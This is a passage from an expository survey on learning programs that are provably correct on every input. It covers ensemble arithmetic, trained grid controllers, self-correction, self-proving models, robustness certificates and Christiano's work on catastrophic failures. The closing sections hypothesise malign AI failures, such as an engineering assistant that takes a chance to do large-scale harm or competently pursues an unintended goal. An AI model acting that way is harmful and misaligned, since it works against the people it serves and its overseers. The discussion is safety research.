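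A training example shows the correct response to one such local pattern, with the rest of the input blank. The bits in a column form three patterns that contain a 1 (01, 10 and 11), and an incoming carry is a fourth. Adding two ℓ-bit numbers therefore requires 4ℓ examples. For 10-bit numbers that is 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. Multiplication takes 21ℓ examples, or 210 for 10-bit numbers, and at most 430 rounds.

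The proof concerns networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, for which an exact formula gives the result of training. For each output bit, the formula gives a weighted vote of the training examples. Examples whose pattern appears in the input have a positive weight, and all others have a small negative weight. The vote gives the right answer as long as fewer than four non-matching examples set the same output bit, and no more than one ever does.

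The vote describes the average over all random initial weights, and a single network deviates from it by chance. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average the outputs of many separately trained networks and round the result to 0 or 1. For the rounded result to be correct on every input and in every round with high probability, the number of networks has to grow roughly in proportion to ℓ², so doubling the length of the numbers requires about four times as many networks.

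The lower bounds for symmetric learners don't apply here because the training set is not random and contains every local pattern. But the guarantee depends on a fixed encoding that keeps the training patterns from interfering with one another, and longer numbers require new networks. Back de Luca and colleagues checked the formula numerically for addition and multiplication. They trained real networks, each with 50,000 hidden units, only on the task of rearranging the bits of an input.

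*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* extends the method to graphs, which are sets of connected nodes, such as towns joined by roads. All nodes share one small trained ensemble, so the training set need not grow in proportion to the size of the graph. It does grow with D, the largest number of connections a node may have. In message flooding, where nodes pass a message to their neighbours until every node has it, the number of training examples is proportional to D² and the number of networks in the ensemble to D⁴. For breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from a starting point, the ensemble grows with D⁶, so doubling D multiplies its size by 64.

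For message flooding, the calculated bounds on the number of networks reach the thousands even when D is below 10. Message flooding was the only algorithm for which the researchers could feasibly train the ensembles. On trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as they added networks, with far fewer than the bound requires.

Some similar-sounding work guarantees much less. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn a logical formula from random labelled inputs and convert it exactly into a neural network, so the network computes the formula on every input. But they bound only the learned formula's average error under the uniform distribution, and this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

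If the target depends on very few bits, this can still be enough. Two different rules that depend on the same five bits disagree on at least 1/32 of all inputs, so if the learner has found the right five bits, an average error below 1/32 means no errors. With 100 input bits, the formula in the theorem gives about 58,000 examples to reach that error, up to an unspecified constant factor.

The method looks for pairs of training inputs that differ in one bit and checks whether the label changes, but such pairs can be hard to find. In a billion uniformly random 100-bit inputs, the expected number is about 4 × 10^−11. Ghoukasian and Kratsios base their theoretical analysis on an idealised setting that supplies these pairs directly, which is close to allowing membership queries.

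### Arithmetic from recorded steps

The networks of Back de Luca and colleagues must be retrained for longer numbers. Papazov and colleagues made a single network work for numbers of any length by giving it space to write.

Their network controls an agent on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step the agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and then either moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. The network's internal state has a fixed size and cannot hold a long number, so the agent keeps long numbers on the grid. It needs to remember only a few things at a time, such as whether there is a carry.

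Papazov and colleagues produced training data by writing a correct controller for each task by hand and recording its steps. The recordings leave out the controller's internal state, so the network has to learn what information to keep.

In the network's main design, the state is a list of numbers, h. Each symbol x has three tables of learned weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When the agent reads x, the new state is A[x]h, while B[x]h gives a score to every symbol it could write and C[x]h gives a score to every move. The agent writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. For binary addition, the state has 11 numbers and the whole network has 891 weights.

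| Task | Recordings | Longest training numbers | Weights | Longest numbers tested | Training schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

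To pass, a network had to choose the correct symbol and move at every step. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps. Papazov and colleagues set the maximum test lengths in advance, so the successful networks may also work for longer numbers.

The special design is not essential, because two standard kinds of recurrent network also passed both binary tests after training on the same number of recordings. Like the special design, these networks update an internal state at each step. Earlier transformers trained with various aids typically handled numbers only two to seven times as long as those in training, and their accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer.

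Papazov and colleagues also trained a network to run other programs. Its grid holds an input and a description of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can express any algorithm. A network with 4,335 weights learned from 75 recordings of five such machines running on inputs of at most five symbols. With no further training, it ran those five machines and five new ones correctly in tests of up to 500 symbols.

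### Why long tests are not enough

The Neural GPU, the addition network that failed on long carries, shows why Papazov and colleagues did not rely on tests alone. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced it in 2015 and trained it on about 200,000 pairs of inputs and answers, without intermediate steps. It learned binary addition from numbers of up to 20 digits and then added random 2,000-digit numbers without error. Later researchers found that it also failed on some highly regular inputs.

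Random tests miss long carries because random inputs rarely produce them. A carry starts in a column where both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4, and passes through each further column with probability 1/2. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least 20 more is therefore 2^−22. Only about one in 2,000 random pairs of 2,000-digit binary numbers contains such a carry.

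To guard against this, Papazov and colleagues tested each length with ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. All nine of their binary-addition networks passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed when the repeated-digit pairs were included. On the same kind of test, the Neural GPU reached at most 20 digits for addition and 8 for multiplication.

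Training on every short input does not determine what a network will do on longer ones. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers that match every correct recording up to the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs. For binary addition, the correct controller needs 11 internal states and the incorrect one needs 14. Some of their networks were large enough to represent the incorrect one but still learned to add correctly, so the recordings alone do not explain the success. Gradient descent must also tend to find rules that keep working on longer inputs, and nobody yet knows why or how reliably it does so.

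Papazov and colleagues proved that there is no general way to calculate how long a test has to be. No algorithm can take the descriptions of any two grid controllers and return a length L such that, if the controllers behave identically on all inputs up to length L, they behave identically on all inputs.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, which is known as the halting problem. For any program P, one can build two controllers that each run P for k steps on an input of length k. If P has stopped by then, the first writes 0 and the second writes 1. Otherwise both write 0. The two controllers behave identically on every input exactly when P never stops. If an algorithm could supply the length L, one could compare the controllers on the finitely many inputs up to that length and so decide whether P ever stops, which is impossible.

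A sufficient length exists for each pair of controllers. If they differ anywhere, it is the length of the shortest input that reveals the difference. The theorem means that no general method can find this length, because the grid is unbounded. For simple machines that read their input once and cannot write, a sufficient length is known. If one has 11 states, another has 14, and they accept different inputs, some input of at most 23 symbols reveals the difference.

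The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular controllers, and Papazov and colleagues pursued such proofs. They first had to turn each network into something small enough to reason about. In one method, they ran a trained network on random inputs, recorded its internal states and grouped those that lay close together. If a group led to inconsistent behaviour, they repeated the grouping with a smaller distance threshold. The result is a small diagram of states and transitions. In the example they plot, the diagram stopped changing after 23 runs.

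Another method uses a version of the network whose weights are probabilities of moving to each state. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the most probable option in each case becomes the discrete rule.

The proof then matches the states of the extracted controller to the phases of the schoolbook algorithm, such as looking for the next digit or writing a carry. It shows that each permitted step produces the right action and leads to a state that matches the next phase. By induction, the controller stays correct for as long as it runs. Five of the eight proofs cover controllers from the grouping method, one for each arithmetic task and one for the program interpreter. The other three cover controllers from the probability method, for binary addition, binary multiplication and the interpreter.

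These proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Papazov and colleagues need an assumption about all future runs to extend them to the networks. For the grouping method, they assume that no further run would change the diagram. For the probability method, they assume that the network's state stays within a fixed small distance of the state it represents, on every valid input and however long the run. If that distance and the rounding errors are smaller than the correct action's lead over the next-best action, the network always chooses correctly.

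The experiments support these assumptions but cannot prove them, for the same reason that long tests cannot prove correctness. In one plotted run, the second most probable option had a probability of about 10^−7. In the worst case, probabilities of that size could add up over the 50 million steps of a long addition. Longer training reduced them to the smallest nonzero numbers the number format can represent. A developer who wants a guarantee without these assumptions can run the extracted controller and discard the network.

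### What the developer has to supply

The recordings contain far more information than pairs of inputs and answers, so a comparison with the Neural GPU's 200,000 examples overstates the newer method's advantage. A general method needs some extra information, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even if it chooses the inputs. His theorem does not rule out learning one particular function, such as addition, this way.

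In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song had already proved that a neural network called a Neural Programmer-Interpreter had learned exact decimal addition and several sorting algorithms. Its training recordings also marked where each subroutine began and ended. Papazov and colleagues did not use these marks, and they added multiplication and the program interpreter to the tasks.

The grid also makes the task easier. The designers chose the symbols, the moves and the layout of the numbers, and for the interpreter they added three special symbols that let the agent jump between distant places. The network never has to find the numbers in a paragraph or decide whether to add or multiply them. Even in this setting, the version with probabilities failed to fit small sets of decimal recordings.

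The most serious limitation is that someone must already know the algorithm. The addition recordings came from a handwritten controller that already adds perfectly, and the proof works by showing that the learned controller does the same thing as a known algorithm. The experiments do establish that gradient descent can find an exact rule from a small amount of evidence about behaviour, which might have seemed doubtful given the lower bounds for random examples.

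The interpreter is somewhat more general, because it can run programs that were not in its training data. But someone still has to write each program as a table of states and symbols. An insurer who wants exact payouts, for example, starts with the wording of a policy. A learned system would first have to translate that wording into a program, and if it mistranslated a clause, the interpreter would run the wrong program exactly as written.

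## The view that answers should be checked one at a time

Someone who needs the right answer to one question only needs a way to check that answer, or to repair it if it is wrong, rather than a classifier that is right on every input. A system can therefore be trustworthy on all 2^n inputs even if the learned program inside it errs on many of them, provided that a reliable procedure withholds, corrects or checks each answer before anyone acts on it.

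### Answering only when sure

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) allow a learned program to output "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program outputs "Yes" only on inputs with label 1 and "No" only on inputs with label 0. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstains on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution.

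A learner can be reliable by keeping every rule in the concept class that fits the examples and answering only when all of these rules agree. If the target belongs to the class, it is one of these rules, so a unanimous answer must be correct for every input, wherever the input comes from.

Suppose the target is the monotone conjunction on four bits that requires bits 1 and 3 to be 1. The learner first sees 1110 with label 1, which rules out bit 4 as a requirement. It then sees 0111 with label 0. Bits 2 and 3 are both 1 in that string, so the target must require bit 1. Four conjunctions still fit: bit 1 alone, bits 1 and 2, bits 1 and 3, and all three bits. They all output 1 on 1110 and 1111, and 0 on the eight strings that begin with 0. They disagree on the other six strings, so the learner abstains on those, including 1010, whose correct label is 1.

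The learner is never wrong when it answers 1, because the bits it keeps always include every bit the target requires. But it may rarely be able to answer. Suppose the inputs are uniform 100-bit strings and the target requires 60 of the bits. The learner will almost certainly never see an example with label 1, so it keeps all 100 bits. It can then safely answer 0 on an input only if some example has a 1 everywhere the input does. For a random input and a random example, the probability of this is (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10^−13. After a billion examples, the learner can answer at most about one random input in 3,000, although a program that always outputs 0 would be wrong less than once in 10^18. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 proof by Kivinen that learning without errors and with few abstentions takes exponentially many examples, even for rectangles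 and uniform inputs.

The learner abstains so often because the candidate rules' disagreements add up. With K candidates, the simplest way to keep abstentions below ε is to eliminate every candidate with an average error above ε/K. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to K, whereas the number needed for low average error grows only with the logarithm of K.

Rivest and Sloan keep K small by having a teacher break the target into steps, which requires the teacher to know how the rule is built. In their example, the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, the teacher first labels people by whether they are the taxpayer's child or parent, then by whether they are under 19 or in college, and so on. Each new concept joins two attributes or earlier concepts with "and" or "or". With 100 attributes and 50 earlier concepts, there are only about 90,000 ways to do this,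 and about 140 million examples are enough to keep abstentions below 1% for a single step. The resulting program can output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, instead of misclassifying her.

Goldwasser and colleagues accept a small error rate and in return need no such teacher. Their guarantee covers test inputs from any source, including an adversary who has inspected the classifier. The learner must see a batch of test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to answer. It proceeds as follows:

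1. Train a classifier h in the usual way.
2. Look for a rule in the concept class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and repeat step 2. Otherwise, use h to answer the remaining inputs.

After the last rejection, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. Otherwise, the target itself would be a rule of the kind that step 2 looks for, and the search would have continued. The procedure never rejects a training input, so it rejects few new inputs from the training distribution.

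For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, the theorem requires about 53 million training examples and as many test inputs to bring both the errors and these unnecessary rejections below 1%. Ordinary learning needs about 7,400 training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that part of this increase is unavoidable, because the number of examples must grow with 1/ε² for some classes. Step 2 also requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary labelled data, which can be computationally hard.

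This method protects the batch as a whole but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. An adversary who finds one input that causes an error and fills the batch with copies of it will fail, because the copies make the disagreement large enough for the search to find. A single copy may still get a wrong answer. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, the learner may have to reject nearly all of them.

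### Repairing a program with its own answers

For some targets, the right answer on a difficult input can be worked out from a program's answers on other inputs. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, call this self-correction. The simplest case is a parity rule f and a program P that computes f correctly on 99% of the cube.

The string x + r is the sum of x and r, added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. Parity is linear under this addition, which means f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r) for any r. If f is the parity of bits 1 and 3, x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. Both f(1101) and f(0110) are 1, and their sum is 0, which is the correct label of 1011.

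To find f(x), the corrector picks a random r and outputs P(x + r) + P(r). The string r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, even though x is fixed. Each call to P therefore returns a wrong answer with probability 1%, so the sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. This is true of every x, including those on which P is wrong. If the corrector repeats the procedure with 21 independent strings and takes a majority vote, the probability of a wrong answer falls below 10^−13. On 100 bits, P may be wrong on more than 10^28 inputs, all of which may have been chosen by an adversary who could not predict r.

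A developer can draw the random strings once and reuse them for every input. With 61 strings, the majority is wrong on a given input with probability about 3 × 10^−36. The probability that the corrected program is wrong on at least one of the 2^100 possible inputs is at most 2^100 times that, or less than one in 200,000. Each answer takes 122 calls to P. For parity, the developer can then use the corrected program to answer the 100 membership queries that identify the rule exactly, and discard P.

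All this assumes that P is wrong on only a few inputs. Rubinfeld and colleagues also designed tests that check this without a list of correct answers. The main test picks random strings x₁ and x₂ and checks whether P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂). A program that nearly always passes must be close to some linear function, but it may be the wrong one. For example, a program that always outputs 0 passes every time. If P is supposed to multiply by y modulo R, the tester therefore also checks that P(z + 1) exceeds P(z) by y. According to Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003), about 7,100 trials are enough in this case to pass programs that err on fewer than 1 in 864 inputs and fail those that err on more than 1 in 16, with 99% confidence.

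The target function f must be randomly self-reducible, meaning that f(x) can be computed easily from the values of f at inputs that are each random on their own. Warmbrand lists integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields. To multiply x by y, for example, the corrector splits each number into two random parts and adds up the four products, so it never has to multiply anything large itself. The method doesn't help with addition, because the corrector would already have to add correctly.

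Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994), in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, note that every self-corrector known at the time used some form of this property, but nobody had proved it necessary. For polynomials of degree d over a finite field, *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) states that each trial takes d + 1 calls to the program, which may err on at most a fraction 1/(4(d + 1)) of inputs. At degree 100, each trial takes 101 calls, and the program may err on at most about 0.25% of inputs.

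Self-correction cannot help with classes in which two possible targets differ on very few inputs. Suppose that two targets differ on a fraction p of inputs. A program that computes one of them perfectly has an error rate of p if the other is the target. No corrector can return both targets' answers from the same program, so none can tolerate an error rate of p. For "greater" and "greater or equal" on two 50-bit numbers, p is 2^−50, so self-correction cannot repair a network that has learned the wrong one. It also cannot help with monotone conjunctions, two of which may differ on a single input.

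*Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015) gives a self-corrector for rules with low sensitivity, meaning that no input has more than s bits that would each change the label if flipped alone. Two different rules of this kind disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−2s) of inputs. The self-corrector works if the program's error rate is somewhat lower than this fraction, which for s = 5 means less than one in a thousand.

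Even linear functions become harder to correct if their values are ordinary numbers. If f(x) is a weighted sum of the bits of x with real weights, adding two strings bit by bit, without carrying, no longer adds their values, so the trick for parity fails. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) gives a replacement that tolerates errors on nearly a quarter of all inputs and needs only slightly more than log n calls.

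The difficulty is easiest to see at the string of all ones. The program may be wrong on every string whose number of ones is far from n/2, since such strings are rare. The corrector must therefore compute the value at the all-ones string from values at nearly balanced strings, which have about as many ones as zeros. Amireddy and colleagues construct about log n balanced strings that make this possible, and an earlier lower bound shows that the number cannot be much smaller. The result does not extend to linear classifiers, which output only whether the sum passes a threshold, because two such classifiers can differ on a single input.

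### Answers that come with proofs

A checker does not need this algebraic structure if the program supplies evidence for its answer. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, along with the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. A simple checker can confirm the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6. This proves the answer correct regardless of how the model found the numbers 3 and −2.

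Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, built a theory of learning on this idea. They use interactive proofs, in which a fast checking program, the verifier, may question a more powerful prover over several rounds before it accepts or rejects an answer. The verifier must satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer on every input.
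- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The soundness condition covers provers with unlimited computing power and a complete description of the verifier, so it also covers a trained model that behaves in ways its developers never anticipated. The developers do not need to understand the model, but someone has to design the verifier by hand and prove it sound.

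The guarantee for how often the model can convince the verifier is an average over inputs. If the verifier accepts on a fraction β of inputs from some distribution, the model is correct on at least β − s of them. Amit and colleagues propose raising β by training the model to imitate records of successful proofs, or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's decision as the reward. They trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers, and the best version succeeded on 96% of inputs, according to Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. On the other 4%, the user gets a rejected answer instead of an unnoticed mistake. But if a user's inputs differ from the training distribution, the model may be able to prove hardly any of its answers.

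Producing a proof can take much longer than producing an answer. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) deals with proofs that a logical formula has no satisfying input. A SAT solver must establish this to show that a network encoded as a formula never errs. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof, but the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver.

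In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean serve as the verifier. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Papazov and colleagues had to check GPT-6 Astra's arguments themselves. If the proofs had been written in Lean, they would have needed to check only that the formal theorems matched the claims they intended to prove.

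*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) applied such checks to small learned components that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. Training succeeded in 23 runs and failed in five. The paper proves that all 23 successful components answer correctly on chains of any length, as long as the statements contain no cycle, and Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The proof method also rejected all five failures. One of these answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when it ran until it settled, but it was wrong on chains of four or more statements when it ran for only the number of steps the system allows. The proofs assume that the component receives the right input bits. How reliably a language model extracts those bits from a text still has to be measured.

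Replacing Lean with a language model means giving up soundness. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged proofs that they had written, and were right in 81% to 92% of cases. The newer models that have replaced them may judge better, but high average accuracy does not guarantee soundness. If a checker had an independent one-in-ten chance of accepting each wrong proof, a prover that kept submitting wrong proofs would get one accepted after about ten attempts.

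### Certificates for flipped bits

Even when nobody can prove that an answer is right, it may be possible to prove that an adversary could not have changed it by flipping a few input bits. The verifiers in annual competitions do this by analysing a network's internal structure, which becomes very slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. The method first used Gaussian noise on real-valued inputs. Lee, Yuan and colleagues adapted it to discrete inputs in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

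The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of the input x, each with some bits flipped at random, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 20%, and an adversary changes one bit of x to get x′. Any noisy string is then at most four times as likely to come from x′ as from x, because the inputs differ in only one bit, which the noise leaves unchanged with probability 80% and flips with probability 20%. If the ordinary classifier labels more than 87.5% of the noisy copies of x "spam", other labels account for less than 12.5%. Their share of the noisy copies of x′ can be at most four times as large, which is less than half, so "spam" is still the most common label.

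With r changed bits, the factor can reach 4^r, but only for the few noisy strings that agree with x′ at all r changed positions. Lee and colleagues compute the exact worst case by sorting the strings by this factor and assuming that the classifier makes its mistakes on those with the largest factors first. For n bits, they need to consider at most (n + 1)² groups of strings instead of 2^n strings.

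The share of noisy copies that must receive the same label rises quickly with the number of flips, as the middle column of the table shows. The last column is for randomized ablation, a method Levine and Feizi proposed in 2019 that hides most of the input instead of flipping bits. The figures are for a classifier that sees a random 50 of 1,000 bits.

| Flips the adversary may make | Share needed with 20% bit-flip noise | Share needed with 50 of 1,000 bits visible |
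|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 64.3% |
| 6 | 99.90% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 99.997% | 90.3% |

Ablation needs smaller majorities because a flip can affect a vote only if the flipped bit is visible. Ten flips touch a random selection of 50 bits about 40% of the time, so a label with more than 90.3% of the votes keeps its majority. But the classifier must classify the input from 5% of its bits. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes ablation as the best earlier method and adds nearly tight certificates for the weaker property that the label stays among the k most likely.

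The certificates hold for classifiers of any size, but the developer must estimate the shares by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true share is above 99.97%. With 20% bit-flip noise, this certifies the answer against up to six flips, but each answer requires running the classifier 10,000 times.

The certificate may also be too cautious, because it assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. Lee and colleagues searched exhaustively for changes to images of handwritten digits that would cause errors. They found that 95.4% of the images were classified correctly no matter which single pixel an adversary changed, and 92.6% no matter which two. They judged their certificate reasonably tight for one pixel.

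Smoothing provides the constant-in-the-ball guarantee, so it shows that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. The method also works only for targets whose labels usually stay the same when noise is added to the input. Parity is among the worst targets for smoothing, although it is the easiest rule to self-correct. If the target is the parity of 20 bits, a noisy copy of an input keeps the original label barely more than half the time, so smoothing can't certify even a perfect classifier.

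### Tasks without a checker

The main objection to checking answers is that many tasks have no efficient checker, and often no formal definition of a right answer. When there is a definition, checking is possible surprisingly often. Amit and colleagues cite Shamir's 1992 theorem that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, although the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. But no such theorem covers whether a legal contract is well drafted, because only human judgement settles that.

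A person could act as the verifier, but people make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that research on checking model outputs at the time of use mostly assumes the checker is error-free. Another option is to learn the verifier, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) does because earlier systems, including that of Amit and colleagues, depend on verifiers designed by hand.

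*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a learner can find a sound verifier from examples of correct reasoning alone, if the true verifier belongs to a known finite class. A natural way to do this, similar to Rivest and Sloan's method, is to accept a piece of reasoning only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. The drawbacks are also similar. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the learned verifier may still reject some correct reasoning. It is also hard to confirm that the class contains the true verifier when the task has no formal definition.

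Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a model could at least save most of the human effort. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The model carries out a long computation that relies on many of the oracle's answers, and the verifier should be able to check the result by asking the oracle only a few questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every answer being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all.

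One exception is an oracle that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. A single question is then enough, though the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. Any database can be written this way, but one value of the polynomial generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy must have computed that value.

The other exception is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To pass off a wrong result, a model must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, which spot checks are likely to detect. If ε is 1%, 500 random checks have less than a 0.7% chance of missing every false answer, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. The verifier must also make sure that the model asked the oracle the right questions, which is the difficult part of the proof.

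Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one judgement means little. But their example is a contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority can make a task robust. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. Three changed answers out of 5,000 can reverse the verdict, so ε must be below 0.06%, and the verifier needs on the order of 1,700 human judgements, compared with 1,000 for reading the whole contract once.

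## The view that only catastrophic errors must be excluded

Paul Christiano argues that good average performance is not enough for a powerful AI system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. In his view, a system that must act before anyone can check its decision, such as a driverless car that has to brake, must already be safe when it acts. It need not be right on every input, because most mistakes are tolerable and developers need to rule out only the catastrophic ones. He believes this may be achievable even in the worst case, but he also counts its difficulty among the most likely reasons that people might fail to make powerful AI safe with current machine learning methods.

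### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's 2016 model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. For a classifier, the transcript is one input and one label. During training, the developer can show any transcript, real or invented, to an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic. Training can therefore begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle.

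The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophic decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. Christiano measures performance by the probability that the agent causes a catastrophe and by its total reward if it does not. The reward matters because an agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, such as never opening a valve that is dangerous to open at the wrong moment. The agent should do as well as the best policy, within some chosen class, that never makes a catastrophic decision.

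Excluding only catastrophic errors can be much easier than learning exactly, as monotone conjunctions illustrate. Suppose that an output of 1 opens a valve, and the only catastrophic error is opening it when the correct label is 0. The usual procedure for learning conjunctions errs only by outputting 0 where the target outputs 1, so it never makes a catastrophic error, however few examples it has seen. Learning the same class exactly takes exponentially many uniformly random examples. But if the catastrophic error is leaving the valve shut when the correct label is 1, the same procedure does not rule it out.

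The conjunction learner is safe only because the target is known to be a conjunction. Christiano wants to make much weaker assumptions by relying on the oracle. In his idealised method, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever the agent causes a catastrophe, the developer adds the transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. If the learner is competent, the number of corrections is at most the time it needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This resembles learning from equivalence queries, except that only catastrophic counterexamples count. The obstacle is that the search takes exponential time.

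The model also requires a policy that avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One commenter pointed out that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environments produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. So either the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions, or the environment has to have limits.

### Benign and malign failures

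In 2018, Christiano narrowed the aim further. He calls a failure benign if the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, whether it behaves erratically or in a way that serves an attacker who has found the weakness. A failure is malign if the system remains competent but uses its abilities to pursue a goal nobody intended. The small transformer that gave −000000 as the difference between two equal numbers failed benignly, whereas an engineering assistant that recognised a chance to do large-scale harm and took it would fail malignly.

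Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Like human incompetence, these failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they do not systematically work against human values. Malign failures do, because they favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong. He thinks malign failures are also less likely than benign ones, and that it may be possible to avoid them in every case.

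The boundary between catastrophic and tolerable errors is not always sharp. Suppose a program predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, and the program will competently pursue the wrong goal. Christiano hopes to avoid this by aiming for corrigible systems, which people can still correct, rather than optimal ones, though he calls this hope highly speculative.

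The definition of a catastrophe has also narrowed. Christiano's example in 2016 was a car that hits a pedestrian. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 document from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano now directs, classes that accident as undesirable but not catastrophic. It gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. The narrower definition makes the goal more attainable but less useful to a carmaker.

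Christiano's optimism depends on having an overseer considerably smarter than the model being trained, which would act as the oracle. He hopes to build this overseer by amplification, which combines people and AI systems into a team more capable than any member. Such an overseer could probably recognise a malign answer when shown one, but the problem of finding a model that never gives one would remain. He suspects earlier researchers were so pessimistic partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

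Catastrophes may still be hard to separate from ordinary errors when a system carries out a large task. If the task consists of many small decisions, voting among several copies can make up for a few independent mistakes. Mistakes with a common cause are more dangerous, because together they can produce a catastrophe even if no single decision looks catastrophic.

### Searching, proving and looking inside

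Christiano proposes three techniques and expects developers will need to combine them. In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, replaces exhaustive search. It acts as the environment and wins if the agent does something catastrophic. The developer adds each win to the agent's training data and begins a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row.

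The adversary may miss some failures no matter how hard the developer tests. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. At that rate, a year of searching finds about 24 failures, and a million times as much searching finds only 20 more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will expose failures that the adversary never found.

Verification tries to prove that no bad input exists. This is computationally infeasible for some networks, but Christiano notes that developers can train a network to be easier to verify and may only need to prove a weak property that it satisfies by a wide margin. He thinks specifying the property is the more serious difficulty, since nobody can write down a formula for "catastrophic".

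One way round this is to train a model of the overseer's judgements and use that as the specification. The specification isn't used in the system's daily operation, so it can be slow, and verification would give a fast model the reliability of the slow one. Developers could then amplify the verified model into a stronger overseer and repeat the process. The first step still requires a model that people trust for reasons other than verification.

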